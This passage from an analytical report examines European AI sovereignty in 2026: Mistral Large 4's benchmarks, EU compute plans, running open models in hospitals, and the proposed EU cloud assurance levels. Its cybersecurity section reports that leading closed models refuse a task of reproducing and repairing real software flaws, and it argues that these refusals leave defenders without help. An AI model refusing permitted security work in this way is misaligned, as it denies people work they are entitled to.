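The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimated the power of its computing equipment at 946 megawatts. The French developer Mistral has its flagship site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Britain's best-known public AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol.

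| Site | AI chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | About 550,000 in mid-2026 | 946 MW |
| Typical frontier training cluster, 2026 | About 100,000 | 130 to 180 MW |
| Mistral, Bruyères-le-Châtel | 13,800 | 44 MW |
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Not given | About 5 MW |

Colossus 2 has about forty times as many chips as Mistral's flagship site. Mistral raised $830 million for that site, according to CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*, which works out to about $60,000 per chip, including the surrounding infrastructure. IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the company plans to reach 200 megawatts by 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030. If it keeps to that plan, all its sites combined will have roughly as much power in 2030 as one American site had in 2026.

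Money explains much of the difference. In September Mistral raised €3 billion (about $3.4 billion) in what it called the largest equity round any European technology company had completed. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single round in May.

### Mistral Large 4

Mistral announced its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model has about a trillion weights but uses only about 50 billion at each step, which keeps down the cost of each answer. It is a mixture of experts, which means that Mistral divided much of it into 128 smaller networks and each step uses four of them, plus one that is always active.

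According to Qubit's *Megérkezett a Le Chonk, vagyis a Dagi, az EU legjobb AI-modellje* (2026), Mistral trained the model from scratch in two months on data in more than 160 languages, using 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. Pierre Stock, the company's vice-president of science, said that Chinese competitors use two to three times as much computing power. If such chips cost $30,000 to $60,000 each and last four years, the hardware cost of using 3,800 of them for two months is roughly $5 million to $10 million. That excludes electricity, salaries, failed experiments and later stages of training, but even several times that figure would be small compared with the hundreds of millions that a frontier programme costs.

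At launch, Mistral said its model could compete with the strongest open models in the world and was "significantly outperforming" any open-weight model from the United States or Europe, as Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk* (2026) reported. The company also called the model the best open one for work in cybersecurity, finance and law. Chief executive Arthur Mensch told journalists that the model disproved "the narrative that Europe cannot compete".

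Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, scored the October preview 38 on its general index and called it the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China. Five Chinese open models scored higher, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. The scores of OpenAI's two closed models come from Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*, which used the same index.

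| Model | Release | Index score | Total weights | Cost per test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Closed | 53 | Not given | Not given |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | Open | 46 | 1.0 trillion | $0.13 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Open | 45 | 753 billion | $2.01 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Open | 44 | 2.8 trillion | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | Open | 42 | 320 billion | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Open | 39 | 552 billion | $0.27 |
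| Mistral Large 4 preview | Open since 29 October | 38 | 1.05 trillion | $1.13 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Closed | 38 | Not given | Not given |

Mistral's claim about American and European open models holds up, but its model does not match the strongest open models in the world, as the company also claimed, at least on general ability. Kimi K3 came out almost three months before the Mistral preview and still beat it by more than five points. The best open models have trailed closed ones by about four months on average, so Mistral Large 4 was probably at least half a year behind the closed leaders when it appeared.

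Mistral's weakest area is programming. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the preview solved 62% of the tasks, against 74% for both GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its strongest area is law. It completed 16% of the tasks on a legal benchmark, against 13% for Kimi K3 and 5% for GPT-6 Astra, though all three scores are low. In finance, the five leading models scored within three points of one another, and GLM-5.3 came first. Journal du Net also ran a few tests of its own against GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Luna. It found Mistral's model weaker at code and analysis but better at writing in French, which is useful to a hospital that needs letters in French.

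### Does it lead in cybersecurity?

Mistral promotes Mistral Large 4 most heavily for cybersecurity. The company says the model ranks among the top five in the world on Artificial Analysis' Cyber Index, and at launch it tied for fourth with GLM-5.3-Flash. The index averages three tests. The preview version scored 82%, the highest of any model, on the test that requires reproducing a real flaw in open-source software and then repairing it.

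The leading closed models score close to zero on that test because they refuse to do it. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%. On the other two tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 50% and Mistral's model about 34%. Mistral's high ranking is therefore partly due to the closed models' refusals rather than a lack of ability.

Refusals are a problem for defenders, though. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief science officer, said that customers sometimes cannot use closed models to defend themselves because access is limited or missing, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Someone who has to prove that a flaw is real before fixing it gets more help from a model that scores 82% than from one that refuses the task. An agency with special access to a closed model such as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, would probably lose capability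 by switching.

Mensch went further in May, when he told a French commission of inquiry that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws as Mythos, and that the army should not let Mythos scan its code because the resulting dependence would be nearly impossible to reverse (The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*). The scores above give little support to his claim about the models, but an army has good reasons to keep its code away from a foreign supplier even if the foreign model is better. However, Mensch sells the alternative, and his company signed an agreement with the French defence ministry in January.

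Mistral kept training the model during the preview and promised "large and rapid improvements in the weeks and months to come", according to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* page puts the version published three weeks later at 26 and the preview at 25, both on an updated index that gives lower scores than the old one. Three weeks is too short to judge a promise about months, and Mistral's bigger clusters may still make a difference.

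### What remains foreign in Mistral's model

Mistral trained the model on Nvidia chips, and its customers will mostly run it on them too. Samsung Electronics, a South Korean company, led the September funding round. Mensch said in May that American investors held less than 30% of Mistral and that he would have preferred European capital, but there was not enough of it. He does not plan to sell the company.

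None of this lets Washington withdraw Mistral Large 4. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* quotes Stock as saying that once the weights are out, "it's impossible to contain access", and notes that anyone, including an attacker, can use them. An American order could still hurt Mistral's next model. At its flagship site's power use per chip, one gigawatt would run about 300,000 chips of the current kind, and Mistral would have to import nearly all of them. The company's growth plans therefore make it more dependent on American export licences.

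Users who prefer a European laboratory also depend heavily on one firm, Mistral, which The Decoder describes as the only EU company with competitive language models. If Mistral failed or stopped publishing its weights, there would be no obvious replacement.

### What governments are paying for

The European Commission's largest plan is for AI "gigafactories", data centres that European-led groups of companies would build with public support. In mid-2026 the Commission planned four or five, each with about 100,000 chips, under InvestAI, a programme that aims to raise €200 billion. By November, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen was speaking of seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

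That price is plausible, since seven clusters at $3 billion to $5 billion each would cost $21 billion to $35 billion. If the size has not changed, the seven sites together would have about 700,000 chips. Colossus 2 had about 550,000 in mid-2026, and its owner plans to reach a million. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity, which adds to the cost of every training run.

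One gigafactory would still be large enough to train a frontier model by 2026 standards if a single laboratory had all of it for months. That seems unlikely, because the many governments and companies paying for it will each want a share of the machines. Europe's reluctance to give one laboratory several billion euros, and then do so again a year or two later, is a bigger obstacle than the total sum.

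The project closest to such a laboratory is the European Future AI Lab, which several European countries have agreed to set up with private partners to work on frontier models. It is due to start in the second quarter of 2027 with more than €1 billion in initial funding (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). That would pay for about one frontier model at the prices expected for late 2027, leaving little for a successor. The lab could do useful research on cheaper training methods, where Mistral's results suggest improvement is possible, or train an open model somewhat behind the leaders.

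Emmanuel Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced in Paris on 3 December that Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens had pledged to work together on AI. Mistral and ASML are to develop computing capacity in Europe. BMW and Siemens, with Airbus and ASML, are to create centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots. Mistral will also work with BMW and Siemens on models for designing and testing vehicles, and with Airbus on low-emission aircraft, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

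The French presidency, which is promoting these projects, says they could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–35. That forecast depends on companies across Europe using the results. Another 80 companies presented about 30 projects worth just over €3 billion, or around €100 million each. Most of the pledge is for AI in factories, vehicles and aircraft, where European companies have their own data and customers, and hardly any of it requires a general-purpose frontier model.

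The Commission is also working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which could buy stakes in companies and projects in AI, semiconductors and satellite communications. The fund doesn't exist yet, but it would address Mensch's complaint about the lack of European capital.

Britain, outside the EU, has smaller aims. The government has committed £2 billion to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its Sovereign AI Unit began investing £500 million in British companies in April 2026, and a separate hardware plan includes a £750 million national supercomputer for 2030. A group of British firms is building an open national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer for release in late 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski see this spending as going towards skills, testing and the ability to run models, and point out that official documents do not claim it will produce a frontier model.

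On 30 November the EU's special envoy for AI industrial strategy presented the Commission with a blueprint calling for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). That period ends between late 2027 and mid-2028, when the Future AI Lab will have been open for about a year at most and the British supercomputer will still be two years away.

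The blueprint also proposes raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, as EUbusiness reports in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026). Europe's share is about 5%, so its capacity would have to grow roughly a third faster than the world's each year for four years. If the world's capacity grew 2.5 times a year, Europe's would have to grow about 3.3 times. Nothing European governments have announced comes near that rate. The 2030 deadline makes more sense for the envoy's other aim, getting AI into manufacturing, health and robotics, because companies can start on that with existing models.

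### Running an open model under national control

Suppose the French health ministry wants inference sovereignty for hospitals such as the one in Lyon, where a language model drafts discharge letters.

The ministry first has to choose a model. The highest score on a general index is a poor guide, because the ministry needs accurate French and correct doses, not a model that can repair software for hours without help. On performance and cost alone, GLM-5.3-Flash would be the obvious choice, because it scored four points higher on the index than Mistral Large 4 with less than a third as many weights. The licence also matters. Anyone may use Mistral's model commercially and train it further, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. A hospital could therefore run its own copy freely, but a French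 cloud company would have to negotiate with Mistral to serve a hundred small clinics.

Next, the ministry keeps a copy of the model. If each of Mistral's weights takes up one byte, the model fits on about a terabyte of storage, which costs very little. The copy should be on French machines, because Mistral published its weights through Hugging Face, an American company. The ministry should also store the software that runs the model, and a record of the original files so it can later check that nobody has altered them.

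Then it has to serve the model, which takes far more hardware than storing it. Although only a small part of Mistral Large 4 works at each step, any part might be needed next, so all the weights have to sit in the chips' fast memory. Mistral's published examples use eight chips. Compressed versions, which store each weight with less precision, run on four to eight current Nvidia chips. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, an eight-chip server costs roughly $240,000 to $480,000. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 chips, which would cost $2 million to $4 million for each copy in service.

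Before doctors rely on the model, the ministry tests it on real notes and compares its letters with ones written by doctors. General benchmarks don't measure how often a model leaves out an allergy. Governments also need people who can look for weaknesses that an ordinary user would miss. Britain has its AI Security Institute for this, and News.at reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency is testing open and closed models.

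The fallback needs continuing work to stay useful, because better open models appear every few months and each replacement has to pass the same tests. Woodward and Rogoyski also want organisations to practise switching from the foreign service to the local one regularly, so that they find problems, such as a local model reading patients' files in the wrong format, before a cutoff happens.

They give rough costs for each form of sovereignty that a state without a frontier developer could buy:

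| What the state buys | Indicative cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Machines under national control that run open or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government or company withdrawing a model |
| Legal control over data, and power to audit the systems that use it | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
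| An open model adapted to the national language or a particular field | Under $10 million per model | Markets that neglect local needs |
| Independent testing, and staff who can run and adapt models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge a model or make use of it |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. If a government spent $100 million on chips alone, it could buy 200 to 400 eight-chip servers at the prices above, but staff, buildings, electricity and replacements would take a good part of that sum. The whole programme still costs much less than a single frontier model will by late 2027. Most of the money announced for sovereign AI goes towards training, although Woodward and Rogoyski report that analysts see most of the economic value in running models.

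### What the fallback covers

This kind of fallback would have kept discharge letters going through the June 2026 shutdown, with some loss of quality. Its first limit is capacity, because a few hundred servers might be too few if every hospital and ministry turned to them on the same evening. Keeping spare machines idle is expensive, but governments can avoid part of that cost by using the open model every day for routine and confidential work and calling the foreign one only for tasks that need it. Staff would then already know how the local model behaves when a shutdown comes.

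It doesn't replace patient records and email in an American cloud, either, and it gives a cybersecurity agency less than it would lose.

An organisation without the staff to run its own servers can buy the service from Mistral AI, which lets customers choose the region where it processes their requests and promises them a level of service. Its European deployment does not rely on other digital service providers, according to the company's announcement, as summarised in Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. The Lyon hospital's supplier would then be under French law, and an order to an American developer or cloud company would not affect it. The hospital would still depend on Mistral's account system, so it should keep the weights or make sure the ministry does.

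### When the best open weights are Chinese

In April 2026 the ten highest-scoring open-weight models on the general index all came from Chinese laboratories, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The best models from other countries were American, made by Google and Nvidia. Meta, which had led in open models for years, kept Muse Spark closed. The small open model it released in August, with 30 billion weights, is well behind Mistral Large 4 and further behind the leading Chinese models.

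Even Mistral has begun to offer customers models from other developers, including Chinese ones. Artificial Analysis lists Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on Mistral's service. Mistral presents a choice of open models as part of sovereignty. This makes sense for customers, who can run a strong Chinese model in a European data centre under European law, but a customer who goes to Mistral for French AI may end up using a Chinese model on American chips.

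For a hospital in Lyon, running a Chinese open-weight model is much safer than sending patients' notes to an API in Beijing, because the notes stay on the hospital's own machines. Some risk remains, because the hospital cannot see what data the developer used to train the model, and testers could miss a bad behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. The hospital can reduce this risk by limiting what the model can access. A program that drafts letters, for example, does not need the internet or the hospital's passwords.

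American politicians have debated the same distinction. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House and the Commerce Department on behalf of 179 founders and companies. It accepted stricter requirements in government and critical systems for models that an adversary's companies control or operate remotely, but argued that published weights run on domestic machines should be exempt unless foreign control, remote access or exposure of data continued. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and other companies said in a joint statement that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, did not sign it and were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

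The pressure has grown since. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' use of Chinese open models a security risk and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs lose their posts when Democrats take over the House in January. If Congress adopted the recommendation, a European company that sells to the US government might have to remove Chinese models from that work even if it runs them at home. A ban on hosting Chinese models in American clouds would affect more Europeans, since many would otherwise run open models there, but it would not affect a hospital with its own servers.

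Washington could also press allied governments to adopt similar rules. An ally with a good open model from outside China would give up less by agreeing.

Beijing might withhold future versions, and its draft export rules would give it the power to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski mention that it might change its policy if someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The developers may also stop publishing for commercial reasons. Without new releases, a fallback that is six months behind the frontier today would be eighteen months behind in a year.

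Mistral Large 4 is valuable mainly as insurance against that. On the October index, the best Chinese open model scored about seven points below GPT-6 Astra, and Mistral's model scored nearly eight points below the Chinese one. As far as one index can measure, a government that refuses Chinese models would therefore lose roughly twice as much in a cutoff. The loss would be much smaller in French legal or medical writing and larger in programming.

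A European laboratory can provide this insurance without catching up with the Americans, as long as it keeps publishing the weights of new models. Each model requires new chips and new money, at a cost nearer Mistral's than a frontier laboratory's. Governments that pay for the Future AI Lab or buy stakes in European developers could make publishing the weights a condition, so that each country could keep its own copy whatever later happened to the developer.

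## What would the EU's buying rules change?

Governments also influence the market as customers, because ministries, courts and public hospitals buy a lot of computing. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the United States cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the European Commission proposed rules on which cloud services they may buy. The rules are part of its European Technological Sovereignty Package, which also covers semiconductors, open-source software and digital technology in the energy sector. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe must not "depend on others" for the technologies that keep its hospitals running, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

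The buying rules are in the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The Act would also support research and speed up data centre permits, aiming to triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years.

### The four assurance levels

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would normally limit public bodies to buying cloud services with one of four "Union assurance levels". Higher levels are meant to leave governments outside the EU less room to interfere. The criteria are in the Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

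| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Company, machines and customer data in the EU; support from outside allowed with safeguards | Staff and support in the EU too | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Staff | No citizenship rule | EU citizens if the buyer asks | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed if the provider shows that a foreign state cannot reach the data or disrupt the service | Only from countries the Commission has approved | Not allowed |
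| Foreign software | Allowed | Allowed with code audits, blocks on remote tampering and a plan for replacing it | As level 2 | Allowed only if no foreign state or company controls its development and maintenance |
| Who checks | The provider | An independent auditor | An independent auditor | An independent auditor |

Buyers can waive some of the location rules, for example by asking for their data to be stored elsewhere. Foreign-controlled providers also face a condition at levels 1 to 3 that seems aimed at China. Their home country must not require companies to report software flaws to its authorities before the flaws are known to have been exploited.

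These criteria largely exclude two inputs, hardware and AI models. The hardware exclusion is explicit, so a provider can reach any level with Nvidia chips. The exclusion of AI models is in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide courts in interpreting an EU law. When customers use an AI service online, only its delivery counts as a cloud service. The definition leaves out the "AI system itself and its underlying model". The June order withdrew two models but left the clouds that hosted them running. Unless Parliament or the Council changes this recital, a service could qualify for a high level without any check on whether Washington can make the developer withdraw the model.

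### Who would have to use which level

Level 1 would be the minimum for public bodies. Each member state would have to assess which public activities matter for "public order" in areas such as health, energy, transport, defence, policing and justice, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each of those activities. It would repeat the assessment at least every two years, and the Commission could overrule a choice it considered inadequate.

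The phrase "public order" refers to an exception in a World Trade Organization agreement. Under that agreement, the EU has promised its trading partners, including the United States, access to many public contracts, but it can make exceptions to protect public order. The European Commission relies on this to justify restricting who can bid.

A public hospital in Lyon would probably need at least level 2 if France decided that its work was important to public order, and level 1 otherwise. If the assessment required it to change provider, it would have up to 12 months to do so. It could still buy a service without the required level in exceptional cases, for example if no reasonable alternative existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if complying would cost far too much. The hospital might use the first exemption if its doctors depended on a model that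 no certified provider offered.

Private companies could choose to do the same kind of assessment. The Commission could make it compulsory for those in highly critical sectors, such as banks and energy companies, but would first have to consult member states and justify the step.

### What would happen to American providers

FleishmanHillard's *Beyond the headlines* (2026) contrasts two early reactions. An association representing large American technology companies called the proposal a "progressive market shutdown", while an article in the news outlet Euractiv described it as "keen to keep Americans on side". Both are partly right, because the rules' effect depends on the level.

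At level 1, an American company could assess itself and then sell through a European subsidiary much as it does now, but at level 4 it could not sell at all.

It is harder to predict whether American-owned providers could qualify for level 2. They would have to show that they had done what was necessary to prevent any foreign state from disrupting the service, and that their owners could not make them carry out foreign sanctions that European law does not recognise. Chavez's point that a sanctions order overrides any conflicting contract suggests that no American company can honestly show this. The European Commission seems to agree, writing that the special versions cloud companies have launched for worried European customers do not solve the core problem. Yet it left level 2 open to foreign-owned providers, so the outcome would depend on auditors whom the providers choose and pay. An auditor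 could not have worked for the provider on related matters in the previous year, and the fee could not depend on the result.

At level 3, the Commission could admit providers from a country that met six conditions. Among other things, the EU must have decided that the country protects personal data adequately, and the country must have no means of compelling a provider to disrupt a service or enforce sanctions the EU does not accept. American export-control and sanctions laws give Washington those means, so on a plain reading the United States would not qualify. Britain might not either, since companies there must obey British sanctions, which do not always match the EU's.

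Two of the six conditions concern trade. The country must keep its market open to European cloud services and give them equal access to its public contracts. Neither condition affects whether a foreign government could switch off a hospital's cloud, and both make it easier for American companies to call the framework protectionist.

### Progress in Parliament and Council

Both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, must agree to the Act. Parliament debated the package on 16 June, four days after the Anthropic shutdown, according to AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty*. On 11 November its two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report, which is not yet Parliament's position. Van Lanschot warned that Europe's critical systems run on foreign technology and that "someone else can switch it off". According to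 Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026), the two support the four levels but think the Commission's version risks "label shopping" and "sovereignty washing". They want common standards and accredited auditors.

Their worry about label shopping is understandable, because a lenient national authority could attract providers if other countries did not look closely at its decisions. A provider would apply to the authority of the country where it has its main establishment, and that authority's recognition would hold throughout the EU. Other countries would have 60 days to object, and the Commission would settle disputes that the authorities could not.

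When telecoms ministers met on 1 December, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's tech sovereignty chief, welcomed "constructive progress" on the Act and said ministers clearly agreed on the need to reduce dependence, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). The agreement they reached that day was on a different law, about satellite services. Greece's digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, backed stronger European sovereignty "without isolationism" and asked for data centres to be spread evenly across the EU. Bitkom's *Cloud AI Development Act* also asks for the framework to stay open to trusted partners.

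Any effect on hospitals is therefore years away. If the Act entered into force at the end of 2027, for example, most of it would apply a year later, when the first national assessments would also be due. A hospital that had to move might finish at the end of 2029. The Commission aims for highly critical public services to run on sovereign clouds by 2035.

### Three providers and one American order

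Three invented companies want to sell the Lyon hospital a service that drafts discharge letters.

The Frankfurt cloud belongs to an American company, but it has German managers and stores all its data in Germany. It would easily reach level 1, and it might find an auditor willing to certify it for level 2. At either level, an order to its American parent could still stop the service and cut off the hospital's access to its records and email.

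The Paris reseller has French owners and staff. It sells a closed American model and runs it on Nvidia chips in its own data centre. The American developer has installed an encrypted copy of the weights there and renews the key every week. The reseller passes the ownership test at level 3, and it could be certified at that level if auditors follow the recital and disregard the model. If the developer then receives a letter like Lutnick's and stops renewing the key, the drafting stops when the key expires.

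A strict auditor could prevent this by treating the weekly key as one of the remote features that providers must block from level 2 up. The developer would then have to let the model, its most valuable asset, run in France without any control over it, and would probably refuse to supply it. If the reseller forwarded the hospital's notes to the developer's servers in the United States, it would fail even level 1 unless the hospital had agreed to let the data leave the EU.

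The Lille host is also French and runs an open-weight model downloaded to its own data centre. No American order can withdraw the model, and an order to Nvidia would affect only future chips and updates. The host could reach level 3 even with a Chinese model, because the model doesn't count towards the level.

The Lille host would have difficulty reaching level 4 because the criteria cover software. Programs generally use Nvidia's chips through software that Nvidia develops and controls, so an American company would have effective control over a component the service needs. Even at levels 2 and 3, auditors would have to examine the source code of security-relevant American components, which may require the manufacturers' cooperation.

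| Provider | Highest likely level | Could an American order stop the service? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt cloud (American-owned) | 1, or 2 with a generous auditor | Yes, including everything else the hospital keeps there |
| Paris reseller (closed American model) | 3, if auditors leave the model out | Yes, by making the developer withdraw the model |
| Lille host (open-weight model) | 3 | No, though chips and updates could run short later |

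The reseller and the host could receive the same certificate, although the June order would have stopped only one of them. A hospital that relied on the certificate alone could not tell which.

### Chavez's objection and the case for public demand

Chavez sees ownership rules as one of the few tools Europe can use without American cooperation, but he objects that they leave American inputs in place, which is also true of the Act. He also fears that Europe would fall behind technologically while it made the change.

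The Commission's criteria address part of this. From level 2 up, support must come from inside the EU, and at levels 3 and 4 it must also come from people and companies free of foreign control. Providers that use foreign software must have a written plan for replacing it if a foreign government restricts it. The plan prepares them for losing American updates but doesn't keep the updates coming. Chavez is right about chips and models, which the levels don't cover.

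Leaving out models matters far more than leaving out chips, because installed chips keep working. But Chavez underrates the effect of changing cloud ownership, which would put a hospital's records and email beyond the reach of an order to an American cloud company.

Supporters of the Act also reply that public demand builds suppliers. The European Commission expects private firms in regulated industries to copy the requirements public buyers set, which would shift the wider market over time. The Parliament's negotiators argue that European cloud providers lack scale rather than ideas, and that public contracts could help them grow. Their argument is plausible, because a provider with a ten-year government customer can borrow to build data centres. European providers have lost market share since 2017, but public buyers had no EU-wide rule steering them towards European clouds in those years,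 so the loss doesn't disprove the argument.

The Act's effect on demand for European providers is uncertain, though. The Commission says most public services would not need the highest levels, and American companies could continue to sell at level 1. The demand reserved for European providers would come mainly from activities that national governments place at level 3 or 4. Governments that want to avoid the cost of switching providers have a reason to choose level 2. The Commission wants European providers' market share to rise by 2035 but does not say by how much.

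Extra demand for European clouds also wouldn't help European models much, because a French cloud can reach level 3 while selling American models. If the aim is to survive a cutoff, the easiest improvement would be to extend the replacement plan to AI models and make providers test it. The draft only requires governments to consider whether using several suppliers would be appropriate.

### European points and open-source software

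A separate part of the Act would favour European technology directly. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would have to give bids some credit for contributing to European industry, such as by using models or chips developed in the EU. The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 and says this credit must not decide who wins.

The extra credit could decide a close contest. Suppose an American bid earns 92 of the 105 points available on other criteria, and a European bid earns 80. If the European bid gets all 15 extra points and the American bid gets none, the European bid wins by 95 to 92. Unlike the assurance levels, this credit could help a company such as Mistral, because models count towards it.

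Supporters of a "Buy European Tech Act" want a stronger preference than these 15 points. A general duty to buy European would create more demand, but it would be harder to defend under the World Trade Organization exception because it would cover purchases, such as a town's library catalogue, that have little to do with public order. It would also favour the Paris reseller as much as the Lille host.

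Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change, protects buyers much as open weights do, whatever the supplier's nationality. The Act would require governments to encourage public bodies to use it, taking security, cost and features into account. Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) calls this "open source first" principle a structural challenge to companies that sell closed software. That seems too strong, because governments would only have to encourage open source, and an agency could still buy a closed product it preferred. The package also sets a target of €2 billion for open source over seven years, according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026).

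The preference might not cover Mistral Large 4, because its licence restricts companies that want to sell it as a service. For a hospital worried about a cutoff, the right to keep running its copy matters more than whether the licence meets the formal definition of open source.

### What countries are doing already

Some governments started before the Commission did. In March 2025 the Dutch House of Representatives passed motions urging the government to rely less on American software companies, partly by building a cloud platform under Dutch control. These motions put political pressure on ministers but do not change the law. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring AI into public administration, and planned to sign a framework agreement by mid-2026. The partnership puts the argument about public demand into practice,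 with two large customers supporting one European developer. It would protect the administrations best if they also kept copies of the models and could run them without either company.

Smaller countries have less buying power, and the Act offers them two kinds of help. Once at least two governments had signed up, the Commission could buy cloud and AI services for public bodies in several countries. Public bodies could also lend each other spare computing capacity through a "EuroCloud Federation", free or at cost. That could ease the shortage of machines if many hospitals switched to their fallback models at once, unless the lending country needed its machines for the same emergency.

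## Can allies obtain binding guarantees of access?

The EU's buying rules could put a hospital's records beyond the reach of an American order, but they can't give a European agency access to a closed model like Mythos 5. Allies could also accept their dependence on American models and negotiate limits on when and how Washington may withdraw access. Soon after the June shutdown, Dada argued in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* that Europe should back its own laboratories but hedge against their failure by bargaining for access to existing frontier models.

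### Access by permission

Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, Axios reported. Since then, officials have mostly influenced access through requests and lists.

OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request and said it had told the government which partners were participating, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), from the Associated Press, reports that only customers the administration had approved could use the model. These accounts differ, because a company that only shares its list still chooses its own customers. OpenAI also said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default.

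In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both statements could be true, since the report was about customers rather than releases. By September companies were competing to join a "trusted partner" programme that let members use the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that outsiders did not know how the administration chose members.

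Even Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models before release, could not count on stable access. In September the White House wanted a US review before the institute tested new OpenAI and Anthropic models, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) summarises a *Telegraph* report that the administration reversed itself about two weeks later. Britain had lost early access and regained it without any change in the law.

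The next order could also be easier to limit to foreigners. Since June, Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If Anthropic can identify foreign users, a future order would do less harm in the United States, and allies would need a guarantee more.

### The EU's wait for Mythos

The EU's experience shows that a guarantee would have to cover both the timing of access and new versions of a model. After lobbying from Brussels, Anthropic proposed in late May to give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the newest version. A person familiar with the matter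 told Bloomberg that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get it either, although the institute had been among the first foreign bodies to test the original Mythos.

The wait for ENISA's access lasted about 15 weeks, but the export controls were in force for only 18 days of it. Foreign institutions' access remained uncertain after the controls ended, and Bloomberg also describes months of wrangling between the EU and Anthropic over the type and scope of ENISA's access. So a promise from Washington would not have been enough, because Anthropic also had to agree.

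The promise would also have to specify which model it covered. Washington could have kept a pledge never to withdraw Mythos 5 while ENISA fell a version behind. A pledge to keep the current model running would be enough for a hospital that uses it to draft discharge letters, but network defenders need the newest model, which Washington is least likely to promise. La Gazette France's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* notes that ENISA had OpenAI's most advanced models in the meantime, including GPT-6 Astra by September.

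### What allies asked for

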